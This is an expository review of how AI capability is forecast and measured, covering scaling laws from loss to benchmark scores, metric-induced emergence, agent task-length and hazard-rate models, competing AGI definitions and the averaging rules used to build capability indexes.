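To forecast a benchmark score, developers usually fit a second curve that predicts the score from the loss. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes this two-step fit as the traditional approach. The fit works only if models with the same loss have about the same abilities.

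Under controlled conditions, improvements in loss do appear as improvements in task scores. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) covers small models, with 14 million to 600 million parameters, trained on either repeated text or paraphrases of it. On every task tested, all the models fell on a single curve relating loss to score. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that the relationship between loss and ability holds when a model's architecture changes, and even when the way it splits text into tokens changes. This is true as long as the training data stay the same, but in practice developers change the data all the time.

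Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models on several text collections. Only 18, or 39%, improved predictably, meaning scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, scattered widely, showed no trend or jumped suddenly. The 39% counts only tasks that a simple formula can extrapolate. Lower loss helps on a larger share, because models also improve on the tasks with jumps.

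The choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a comparison between training datasets. Lourie and colleagues plotted scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, against loss on web text. At a given loss, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to do better than models trained on C4. When they used loss on program code instead, the C4 models seemed to do better. They also compared two sets of experiments that shared ten tasks. On one of these tasks, CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one set but followed a clean trend in the other, which differed in the number of answer choices, among other things.

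Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) are more optimistic. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, they predict benchmark scores directly from compute instead of predicting the loss first, because errors in a two-step forecast compound. Their formula is −log Q = A/C^α, where Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, and C is training compute. They ran 130 experiments and used twelve popular benchmarks. Curves fitted to smaller runs missed the scores of larger ones by 2.0 points on average, with errors of 0.5 points on SciQ, a science quiz, and 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

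These results are compatible with the 39% figure. The Apple team controlled the training recipe, left out runs that scored within five points of chance, and extrapolated to at most 6.7 times more compute. A developer who does the same can expect a decent forecast, but someone comparing models from different companies meets none of these conditions.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) isolates the link from loss to score, which neither of those studies does. It gives the standard S-shaped (logistic) curve each model's true loss, so that no error can come from forecasting the loss. The curve's predictions were still off by an average of 3.56 points across 66 tasks. On MMLU, a broad exam of school and professional knowledge, they were off by 3.6 points, compared with 3.9 for always guessing the average score from past runs, so knowing the true loss barely helped.

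Hu and colleagues' own predictor, a neural network, missed by only 1.99 points. It uses the model's losses on individual tokens and the model's benchmark scores from the first fifth of training. A version that used only the early scores still beat the logistic curve on nine of the ten benchmarks that they list separately. These networks had learned from thousands of other score histories, which few testers have. Even so, the results suggest that a few early scores on a benchmark can predict later scores better than perfect knowledge of the layer below.

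One reason is that loss is an average over many tokens. Two models can reach the same loss while predicting different tokens well, and only some tokens matter for a given test. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) needed losses on more than 200 separate text samples to predict benchmark scores accurately. In machine translation, according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), loss can keep falling while the translations get worse.

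Training after the initial run, such as instruction tuning, weakens the link again. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* notes that this step makes models with the same budget vary enormously. The laws above mostly describe models before this step, not the versions the public mostly uses.

### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

In 2022 Wei and colleagues described what they called emergent abilities, shown by tasks on which small models score near chance and larger ones suddenly do well. If such jumps are real, a developer could watch the loss fall smoothly and still be surprised by what the next model can do.

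Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that the metric often creates the jump. Suppose a model has to give a five-digit answer, and the test counts it as correct only if every digit matches. If the model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, its score is p⁵:

| Digits right | Five-digit answers right | Ten-digit answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
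| 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% |

The first column rises steadily. In the last column, the model seems to learn nothing for a long time and then improves sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers to give credit for near misses, and the improvement looked smooth.

Taking logarithms of the formula gives −ln(score) = 5 × (−ln p), so on this scale the curve for whole answers has the same shape as the curve for single digits but is five times as tall. This may be part of why the Apple team got good fits from the logarithm of accuracy. Taking logarithms doesn't help when every recorded score is zero, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

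*Small-Scale Experiments* concludes that better metrics reduce irregular scaling but don't eliminate it, and Lourie and colleagues cite work on breakthroughs that stay "stubbornly emergent" after a change of metric. Partial credit also isn't always what people want. If a model gets four of the five digits right on an invoice, the invoice is still wrong. The exact-match score is therefore better for deciding whether to use the model, even though the digit score is better for predicting a change.

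Below about 10²¹ training FLOPs, the accuracy of Marin's Delphi models stays near chance, while the probabilities they give to correct answers improve smoothly. Marin therefore forecasts those probabilities and then converts them to accuracy using a curve fitted to other companies' models.

A newer method gets useful scores from weak models by making the test easier. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues gave models part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence each token the weaker one wrote. They varied the amount of help and fitted a single S-shaped surface to accuracy as a function of scale and help. Setting the help to zero gives a forecast for the original test. Using Delphi models with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, they predicted the GSM8K score of the 10²³-FLOP model, 25.9%, to within 3 points. A standard curve fitted to the same models predicted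 a score 13 points too low.

Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3. The standard curve is a weak baseline here, because there is almost no signal to fit when the small models score near zero. In one case it predicted nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%. The hint method also needs correct worked solutions or a suitable stronger model, and it is sensitive to random variation between training runs. On Delphi, the average error was 3.3 points when van Adrichem and colleagues averaged several runs at most budgets, and 10.2 points when they used one run per budget.

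### From single steps to finished tasks

Most benchmark questions are short, while most work consists of many steps. Suppose a task has 100 steps and fails if any step fails. An agent that gets 99% of steps right finishes 0.99¹⁰⁰ of its tasks, or 37%. If it improves to 99.5%, it finishes 61%, so a half-point gain in step accuracy raises task completion by 24 points.

The multiplication depends heavily on the length of the task:

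| Steps in the task | Finished at 99% per step | Finished at 99.5% per step | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 24 points |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8% | 7.5 points |

When the agent's failure rate per step halves, the share of tasks it finishes rises to roughly the square root of what it was. The gain is largest, at 25 points, when that share starts at 25%. A tester would measure a gain of that size in this agent on tasks of about 140 steps, but only a modest one on tasks of 10 or 500 steps.

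The calculation assumes that the agent never recovers from a mistake. If it notices and repairs 80% of its errors, its failure rate per step drops from 1% to 0.2% before the improvement and from 0.5% to 0.1% after. The agent then finishes 82% of tasks before the improvement and 90% after, so the gain shrinks to about 9 points.

The calculation also assumes that every step carries the same independent risk. Suppose the agent never fails a step on half the tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. The average is still 99%, but the agent now finishes 57% of its 100-step tasks instead of 37%. Halving the step failure rate on the harder tasks raises this to 68%. The same step-level score of 99% is therefore compatible with very different task completion rates, and the steps in the test may also differ from those in the job.

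### Ord's half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, tested a version of this calculation on real agents. He used results from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of task AI agents can complete, on 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. Length here means the time a person needs. Ord supposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of that time, like a radioactive atom that may decay at any moment. The chance of success on a task of length t is then

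S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the agent's half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. In the 100-step example, going from 99% to 99.5% doubles the half-life from 69 steps to 138.

Ord's model predicts that an agent will succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 0.32 times as long as its half-life. METR estimated a half-life of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in the data, so the predicted task length is 19 minutes. The measured length was 15 minutes, within the margin of error. Ord judged that his curve fitted roughly as well as METR's, with one adjustable parameter instead of two, but he called for a formal comparison.

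People didn't fit the pattern. They succeeded about half the time on tasks that took an hour and a half, so the model predicts a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Perhaps people are better at correcting mistakes. Ord also pointed out that the human curve mixes people of different ability, which would make success fall more slowly even if each person had a constant failure rate.

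In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption that the failure rate is constant. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible formula, S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k), which reduces to the half-life model when k is 1. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, and k was significantly below 1 for every model.

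This matters most to anyone who needs high reliability. Under the half-life model, an agent is 99% reliable on tasks about 1/70 as long as its half-life. If k is 0.6, that fraction drops to about 1/1,200, so an agent with a ten-hour half-life would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about half a minute, instead of nearly nine minutes. METR's own curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's, and the task length it gives for 99% reliability is 20 times as long as his. Ord concluded that these lengths are deeply uncertain.

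### Whether the failure rate really falls

A falling failure rate could mean that agents become more reliable as they work through a task, but it could also come from mixing easy and hard tasks. In the example with two kinds of task, the overall failure rate falls even though it doesn't fall for either kind. At the first step, 1% of runs fail. After 100 steps, most runs on hard tasks have failed, so the surviving runs are mainly on easy tasks, and only about 0.2% of them fail at the next step.

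Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that this problem is general. A success curve of the kind Hamilton fitted, with k below 1, is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative because they show how much of the variation comes from differences between tasks. Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's data and found no evidence of a falling rate, while the results for some of the strongest models suggested a rising one.

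That reading, like the 100-step calculation, still assumes that a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. Zhao tested this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, where at each step the model multiplies the previous result by one listed number and adds another. Each 24-step problem was the first half of a 48-step problem. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, tried 100 problems of each length, eight times each.

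In the first experiment, the model got 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when they were the whole task, but in only 573 (72%) when they were the first half of a 48-step task. Three more experiments gave the same result, including one with gpt-oss-20b, a model from a different developer. In that experiment, doubling the task from 48 to 96 steps cut success on the first 48 by 31.5 percentage points.

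Much of the drop came from the prompt. Giving Qwen3-8B longer lists of numbers, while still asking for only 24 results, lowered its success by 11.5 points, though the longer lists added only 144 tokens. The second 24 steps were also harder than the first 24. Under Ord's rule, the chance of getting all 48 steps right should be the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right, but in the first experiment it was about 50 points lower than that.

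The experiment used artificial sums and two fairly small models, with no tools or real work, so the effect sizes may not carry over to agents. But it shows that a per-step score from short tasks can overstate performance on long ones, even when the steps are identical. When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a fresh task, starting from the correct intermediate result, its error rates fell back to about the level of a short task. A company could make long jobs more reliable in the same way, provided somebody can check the result halfway.

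### When the link above is unknown

A lower-layer indicator is most useful as a warning about its own layer. If a training run's loss drifts from the forecast, something has probably gone wrong with the data, the hardware or the settings. The developer can then stop before spending the rest of the budget, without needing to know how loss relates to benchmark scores.

A gain at a lower layer can also be a reason for concern when the score at the next layer is flat. If a model scores 1% on a dangerous task while the probability it gives to correct answers keeps rising, the score may soon rise sharply. Without a tested link between the two measures, nobody can predict when that will happen, or whether it will. It therefore makes sense to start testing the higher layer more often, with hints or partial credit if the plain test gives only zeros.

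Indicators at a lower layer can't be used to detect changes introduced at a higher one. For example, giving a finished model a search tool may greatly improve its success on long tasks, but the loss from its original training run stays the same. That loss also can't be used to predict that a longer prompt will make the model fail at steps it could do before.

The size of a gain at one layer also does not predict the size of the gain at the next. In the table, a half-point gain per step produced a gain of 5, 24 or 7.5 points on the whole task, depending only on the task's length. Anyone claiming the 24-point gain has to run the 100-step tasks. For benchmarks that already repeat their runs, Zhao suggests a small addition: recording whether each run is still correct at a few points fixed in advance. If the tasks also come in matching short and long versions, testers can check whether success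 on the short ones carries over to the long ones.

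## Choosing which abilities count toward general intelligence

A developer who can forecast a benchmark score still has to decide whether the benchmark tests an ability that belongs to general intelligence, and the test results can't answer that question. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives the example of a model that does well on a set of legal questions. Its answers fit the label "general legal reasoning" and fit a narrower label, such as "answering questions about a text that comes with the question", equally well. Both labels cover every question in the test, so adding more questions of the same kind doesn't help anyone choose between them. Only the broader label covers finding current case law when a lawyer asks for it.

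Anyone who wants to measure general intelligence first has to choose which performances to group under one name and how much each group should count. Researchers have tried counting everything, copying the categories psychologists use for people, and measuring how fast a system learns.

### Every computable environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter took the most inclusive approach in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They defined an agent's intelligence as its expected performance in all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

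Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which can be any program that takes the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. A maze, a game of chess and a simulated stock market would all qualify. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The sum runs over every environment.

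Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. Going from total failure to perfect success in the 20-bit environment adds about as much to the agent's intelligence score as a gain of 0.001 in the 10-bit one. A chess program does well in one environment and badly in nearly all the others, so its total score is low.

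Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because it depends on K(μ). Finding a short program for an environment gives an upper limit on K(μ), but there is usually no way to prove that a shorter one doesn't exist. A researcher would have to run every shorter program and check whether any produces the same environment. Some of those programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify which ones. In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness estimated Υ for simple learning programs by testing them in a random sample of short environments.

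The weights also depend on the programming language, because an environment that takes 10 bits to write in one language may take 1,000 in another. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that even a simple agent can score close to the maximum if the language is chosen to suit it. Choosing the language is therefore much the same as choosing which abilities matter, a decision Legg and Hutter had hoped to avoid.

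### Performance and breadth

Legg later helped to write a more practical scheme at Google DeepMind. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) places AI systems on a grid by performance and generality. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. The next three levels require a system to reach the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of adults who have the relevant skill, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Generality has only two values, narrow and general.

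"Levels of AGI" classifies AI systems on a grid of performance and generality. As of September 2023, it placed ChatGPT and its competitors in "Emerging AGI", the lowest general category, and left the higher general categories empty. It classified AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow. The grid doesn't require a system to perform physical tasks, and it rates systems on what they could do, even if nobody has put them to use.

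The placements are now three years old, so the grid is mostly of historical interest. It made clear that a system can have either high performance or generality without the other. But it required a general system to reach its level on "most" cognitive tasks without listing them, so two people with different lists could put the same model at different levels. Morris and colleagues acknowledged that classifying systems unambiguously would require a standard benchmark.

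### Ten domains from tests of people

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, took its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many tests and looking at which scores tended to be correlated. If people who do well at one memory test also tend to do well at another, the two tests probably draw on a shared ability. Most intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow the theory, at least loosely.

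Hendrycks and his co-authors divided cognition into ten domains and gave each one 10 points out of 100. These are the scores they reported in October 2025:

| Domain | Examples | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | comprehension, spelling | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | algebra, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | deduction, planning | 0 | 7 |
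| Working memory | keeping text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | remembering yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | recognising and generating images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech recognition, rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | reading, reaction time | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

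GPT-5 scored 57%, up from 27% for GPT-4. Ten of the 30 points gained came from vision and hearing, where the tested GPT-4 had no abilities, and another 13 came from mathematics and reasoning. The totals alone don't show how much of the rise came from new kinds of input and how much from better thinking.

The paper describes tasks instead of setting fixed questions, and testers use the best tests available at the time to judge whether a system can do them. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the exact questions, but two testers could reach different total scores. The paper doesn't report giving the whole battery to a sample of people. A score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every ability tested, so many well-educated adults would presumably fall short of it.

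*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of competing AGI definitions, credits this definition for fixing its domains in advance. The domains come from an existing theory, so nobody can drop one, such as long-term memory, after a model does badly on it. The paper distinguishes covering many domains from coping with new conditions, which the definition doesn't require. It also finds the definition unclear about whether an ability counts if the system shows it only when prompted.

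The domains also overlap. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) notes that leading models score 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual reasoning test, when they get the puzzles as text instead of images. Poor vision can therefore lower a model's scores for reasoning and working memory as well as for vision, and better vision could raise all three at once.

Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, used the scores to forecast a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He and Hiscott thought that long-term memory storage would need a breakthrough, but they expected ordinary research and engineering to close most of the gaps. On one test of spatial reasoning, for example, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, against a human average of 88.9%.

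As of August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% is therefore a year-old measurement of one model and doesn't show how far current models are from AGI.

### Percentiles of a human sample

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, again including Legg, published a different list in March 2026. It has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-control. It also has two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, which draw on several of the basic ones.

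Both lists have ten entries and draw on research into human cognition, but their entries differ. Two Hendrycks domains, mathematics and reading and writing, together make up a fifth of the Hendrycks score, but neither is a faculty on DeepMind's list. DeepMind lists metacognition and attention as faculties, but neither has its own domain in the Hendrycks score. Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure speed, but they leave it off DeepMind's list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. If a new model were much better only at calculus, its Hendrycks score would rise, but its DeepMind profile might barely change.

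In the DeepMind protocol, testers first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so developers can't train on them, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results. Testers then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty and plot the results as a profile.

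Percentiles put very different tests on a common scale, which raw scores can't do, but they also depend on how much people's scores vary. If nearly every adult scores between 98 and 100 on a test, a system that scores 97 ranks near the bottom, even though it makes only slightly more mistakes. On a test where people's scores range from 30 to 90, a system can gain 20 points and still be in the middle.

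Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the human median on all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample. But few people would be above the median on all ten. The share would be one in 1,024 if the faculties were unrelated, and one in eleven if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution. A system that met this standard would therefore be more consistently capable than most adults, and one that didn't could still be more consistent than a typical person.

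The profiles in the paper are hypothetical, so they don't yet show how close any real model is to AGI. Good tests are also missing for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues launched a competition on Kaggle, a platform for data science contests, to find tests for these five abilities. It offered $200,000 in prizes and took entries from March 17 to April 16, 2026, with results due on June 1. Entrants designed tests and could try them on leading models. A winning test would still need results from a representative human sample before anyone could use it in a profile.

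The two frameworks also disagree about tools. Suppose an assistant can't learn permanently, but it correctly answers a question about last week's meeting by searching notes it saved to a file. Burnell and colleagues would test the complete system, including its built-in tools, and give it credit for the answer. *A Definition of AGI* calls similar workarounds, such as very long prompts and document search, "capability contortions" that hide a missing ability. It predicts that they will fail when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience.

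Testing the complete system makes more sense for someone deciding whether to use the assistant. Burnell and colleagues concede that this has an odd consequence, like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. The objection in *A Definition of AGI* is partly an empirical prediction, which testers could check by asking the assistant about events from six months ago instead of last week.

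### Learning speed

François Chollet rejects lists of skills altogether. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that a developer can give a system almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. If one player needs 100 games to reach a certain level of chess and another needs ten million, they are equally skilled, but the first learned far more efficiently. His measure of learning efficiency therefore accounts for a system's prior knowledge, its experience and how much the new tasks differ from the old ones.

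Chollet's full formula, like Legg and Hutter's, depends on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly. The ARC-AGI tests are his practical substitute. In the original version, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule and requires only basic ideas, such as objects, counting and symmetry, so that extra schooling gives little advantage. He thus tried to hold prior knowledge and experience roughly constant instead of measuring them.

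ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with small interactive environments. The player has to work out the controls and the goal without instructions, and the score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. At launch, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported that people could solve every environment while leading models scored under 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports similarly low scores for later models, with 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

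In November 2026, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% in the standard test setup. His *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, from the same month, quotes ARC Prize figures showing that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in one adapted to OpenAI's models. Models went from almost complete failure to most of the available score in eight months, and the best can now work out many unfamiliar games of this kind.

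The score is weaker evidence that, in general, the models learn as efficiently as people. It counts the actions a model takes during the test but not its earlier training. A developer might have trained its model on thousands of similar games, and under Chollet's definition that experience should count against the model. Two models with the same score could therefore differ greatly in intelligence as he defines it, and developers rarely publish the training information needed to tell them apart.

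The grid puzzles also test perception to some extent. Khoja and Hiscott describe an engineer who enlarged the puzzles without changing their logic and found that models did much worse, though a person would hardly notice the difference.

How much an ARC-AGI result matters depends on which abilities count toward general intelligence. For someone who shares Chollet's view, a rise from under 1% to 79% is progress on the central question. *A Definition of AGI* treats ARC-style abstract reasoning as part of on-the-spot reasoning, which is one of its ten domains. GPT-5 already had 7 of the 10 points in that domain, so a perfect score there would have raised its total only from 57% to 60%.

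### Averaging rules

To get a single score from a list of abilities, someone has to decide how to combine the scores. Suppose a system scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth. The plain average is 90%, but the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores) and the minimum are both 0%.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues against the plain average by asking whether a system that can't retain anything new between sessions deserves to be called generally intelligent. *A Definition of AGI* similarly warns that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and therefore recommends publishing all ten domain scores along with the total.

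The stricter rules have problems of their own, which appear as soon as the weakest domain starts to improve:

| Score in the tenth domain | Plain average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 63% | 9% | 1% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% | 10% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 91% | 50% |

The harmonic mean divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals, so it penalizes low scores even more than the geometric mean does. With the geometric mean, raising the weakest domain from 0% to 1%, for example by answering one memory question in a hundred correctly, raises the overall AGI score from 0% to 63%. Raising that domain from 1% to 50% adds only 30 more points. Using the lowest domain score as the overall score avoids this jump, but improvements in other domains then don't count.

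Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applied a range of averaging rules to the Hendrycks scores. GPT-5 got 58% by the plain average (the current version of *A Definition of AGI* gives 57%), 16% by the geometric mean and 0% by the harmonic mean. Averaging over the whole range of rules from plain to harmonic gave 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should also be zero. Fourati got 16% by replacing the zero with one millionth of the full score. With the current domain scores, a floor of one millionth gives about 15%, while a floor of 1% gives about 39%. A floor of 1% would also raise the 24% to roughly 36%. No ordinary test could distinguish an ability of one millionth from an ability of 1%, so GPT-5's score depends heavily on an unmeasured number.

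Fourati also points out that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, about 10% and 18% for two versions of the model, are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is poor support for the measure because the percentages come from different tests with different units, and an easier or harder set of puzzles would have produced a different match.

How abilities are grouped matters as much as how they are averaged. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning is a weighted average of five abilities. GPT-5 failed one of them, adapting to unstated rules, which is worth only one point out of 100. When Fourati used the geometric mean for these five abilities, the score fell from 70% to 19% with the original weights and to 5% with equal weights.

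The plain average also depends on how abilities are grouped into domains. *A Definition of AGI* treats storing memories and retrieving them as separate domains, although CHC theorists long treated them as one ability. Merging the two and weighting the resulting nine domains equally would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 61%. Counting only knowledge, language, mathematics and reasoning would raise it to 90%. The paper describes equal weighting as only one of many reasonable choices.

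The right rule depends on the purpose. The plain average works for estimating how many kinds of tasks a system can do, provided that the tasks don't depend on each other. The minimum is better when one failure spoils the whole job, as it might for an assistant that has to remember its instructions for a month. Most real work falls between these two cases, and researchers would have to find out how much each weakness limits performance.

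Even a well-chosen average discards information. Reynolds (2026) cites an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 combinations of model and benchmark, the average score changed by a median of only 0.7 percentage points, but scores on individual questions moved by a median of 6.8 points. Some rose and others fell, so the averages alone would suggest that the extra text made almost no difference.

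### Measuring results instead of cognition

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, argues that models of human cognition are useful guides but not enough, because people usually define AGI by its results. The proposed Autonomous AI Index is a weighted geometric mean of ten axes, including autonomy, planning, memory, tool use, coordination, physical action and economic output. It gives extra weight to self-revision, the axis that measures whether a system improves itself without human help.

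Under this rule, a zero on any axis makes the whole index zero. Chojecki's scale has five main levels, from fixed scripts at level 0 to full AGI at level 4. Systems at level 1 can plan and use several tools, but Chojecki gives both level 0 and level 1 a zero for self-revision, so both get an index of zero. The index therefore can't distinguish an office macro from a capable AI agent, and the scale separates them with additional requirements for each level.

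The choice of zero point can also change which system ranks higher under a geometric mean. Chojecki sets zero on each axis at a baseline, such as the performance of a well-tuned language model. Suppose system A has raw scores of 50 and 80 out of 100 on two axes, and system B has 60 and 65. If zero on each axis is a raw score of zero, A has the higher geometric mean, 63% against 62%. If zero is set at a raw score of 40, B is ahead, 37% to 33%. With a plain average, A is ahead in both cases. A geometric mean makes sense only if zero means the ability is absent, and it doesn't mean that when the baseline is the level of a good existing model.

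*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) uses a stricter rule. It groups tests into families, such as reasoning or tool use, and a system's score for each family is its worst result on any set of tests in that family. To reach a level, the system must pass the threshold in every family and keep passing when testers make moderate changes to the tests. The main result is the list of family scores, and combining them into one number is optional.

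This rule would be useful to someone deciding whether to leave a system unsupervised, because success on one reasoning test can't hide failure on another. As a measure of progress, it depends too much on the number of tests, because adding tests makes a system look weaker even if it hasn't changed. If a system's true score is 80 on every test in a family, and random errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, its worst result will average about 74 with 5 tests and about 71 with 20.

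Neither paper measures real AI systems. The first uses synthetic examples, and the second analyses no data. The first also proves that a level 3 system will eventually become superintelligent, but only by assuming that every axis keeps improving at some minimum rate until it reaches the required threshold. People disagree about whether real systems would improve this way.

### Whether human categories fit machines

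CHC theory describes how people differ, and studying those differences can reveal an ability only if some people have more of it than others. Test designers had little reason to cover learning a new job over six months, because nearly every healthy adult can do it and a test session lasts a few hours. An AI system might therefore do well on all the abilities that vary between people and still lack one that all people share.

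As with the bar exam, a machine can have one ability and lack another that usually accompanies it in people. Within reading and writing, *A Definition of AGI* gives GPT-4 full marks for writing clear, well-organised text, a third of the marks for spelling and punctuation, and none for tasks such as finding the missing letter in a word. We could safely assume that a person who writes that well can spell "door". GPT-5 had a similar split in hearing, with full marks for transcribing speech and none for rhythm. A single score for "auditory processing" is a reasonable summary of a person's abilities, but it is a poor guide to what GPT-5 could do with a piece of music.

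Burnell and colleagues accept much of this. They think that some parts of human cognition will probably be irrelevant to AI and that AI systems will probably turn out to have processes that people lack. They offer their list as a starting point and try to reduce the problem by testing what a system accomplishes rather than how. This helps when machines and people use different mechanisms, but it doesn't fix a category that groups abilities that don't belong together in a machine.

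The usual reply is that there is no alternative to using humans as the reference. *A Definition of AGI* calls humans the only existing example of general intelligence, and without them it is hard to say what "general" should cover. Universal intelligence avoids the human reference, but nobody can compute it. Chojecki's axes don't rely on human psychology, but an author still had to choose them. The two papers also contain no evidence that the tasks grouped under one axis belong together any better than tasks grouped by human abilities.

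The reply is convincing about the range of tasks and the level of performance, because if AGI means matching people, testers have to find out what people can do and how well. But they don't have to sort the tasks the way psychologists sort differences between people. They could keep the human range of tasks and test AI systems to see whether success at one task predicts success at another, which is roughly how statistically derived indexes work.

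Data from AI models can also mislead. *A Definition of AGI* cites research showing that many AI abilities rise with the computing power used in training. If larger models are better at both poetry and chemistry, the two scores will be correlated even if the abilities have nothing else in common. A better check is to compare models trained with similar amounts of computing power, or to train one ability and see which others improve. If practice on missing-letter puzzles improved a model's proofreading but not its essays, testers would have a reason to score spelling and composition separately, even if the two are correlated in people.

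## Combining many benchmarks into one capability index

Leading models usually come close to the top score on a benchmark within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, and the benchmark then no longer separates them. Researchers call this saturation. Testers switch to a harder benchmark, so models from different years have few tests in common. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, while GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath. Neither test can be used to measure how far AI advanced between GPT-2 and o3.

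Averaging whatever scores are available would favor models tested on easier benchmarks. GPT-5 mini scored 78% on a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, an average of 48.5%. A stronger model that was tested only on FrontierMath and scored 40% would have a lower average.

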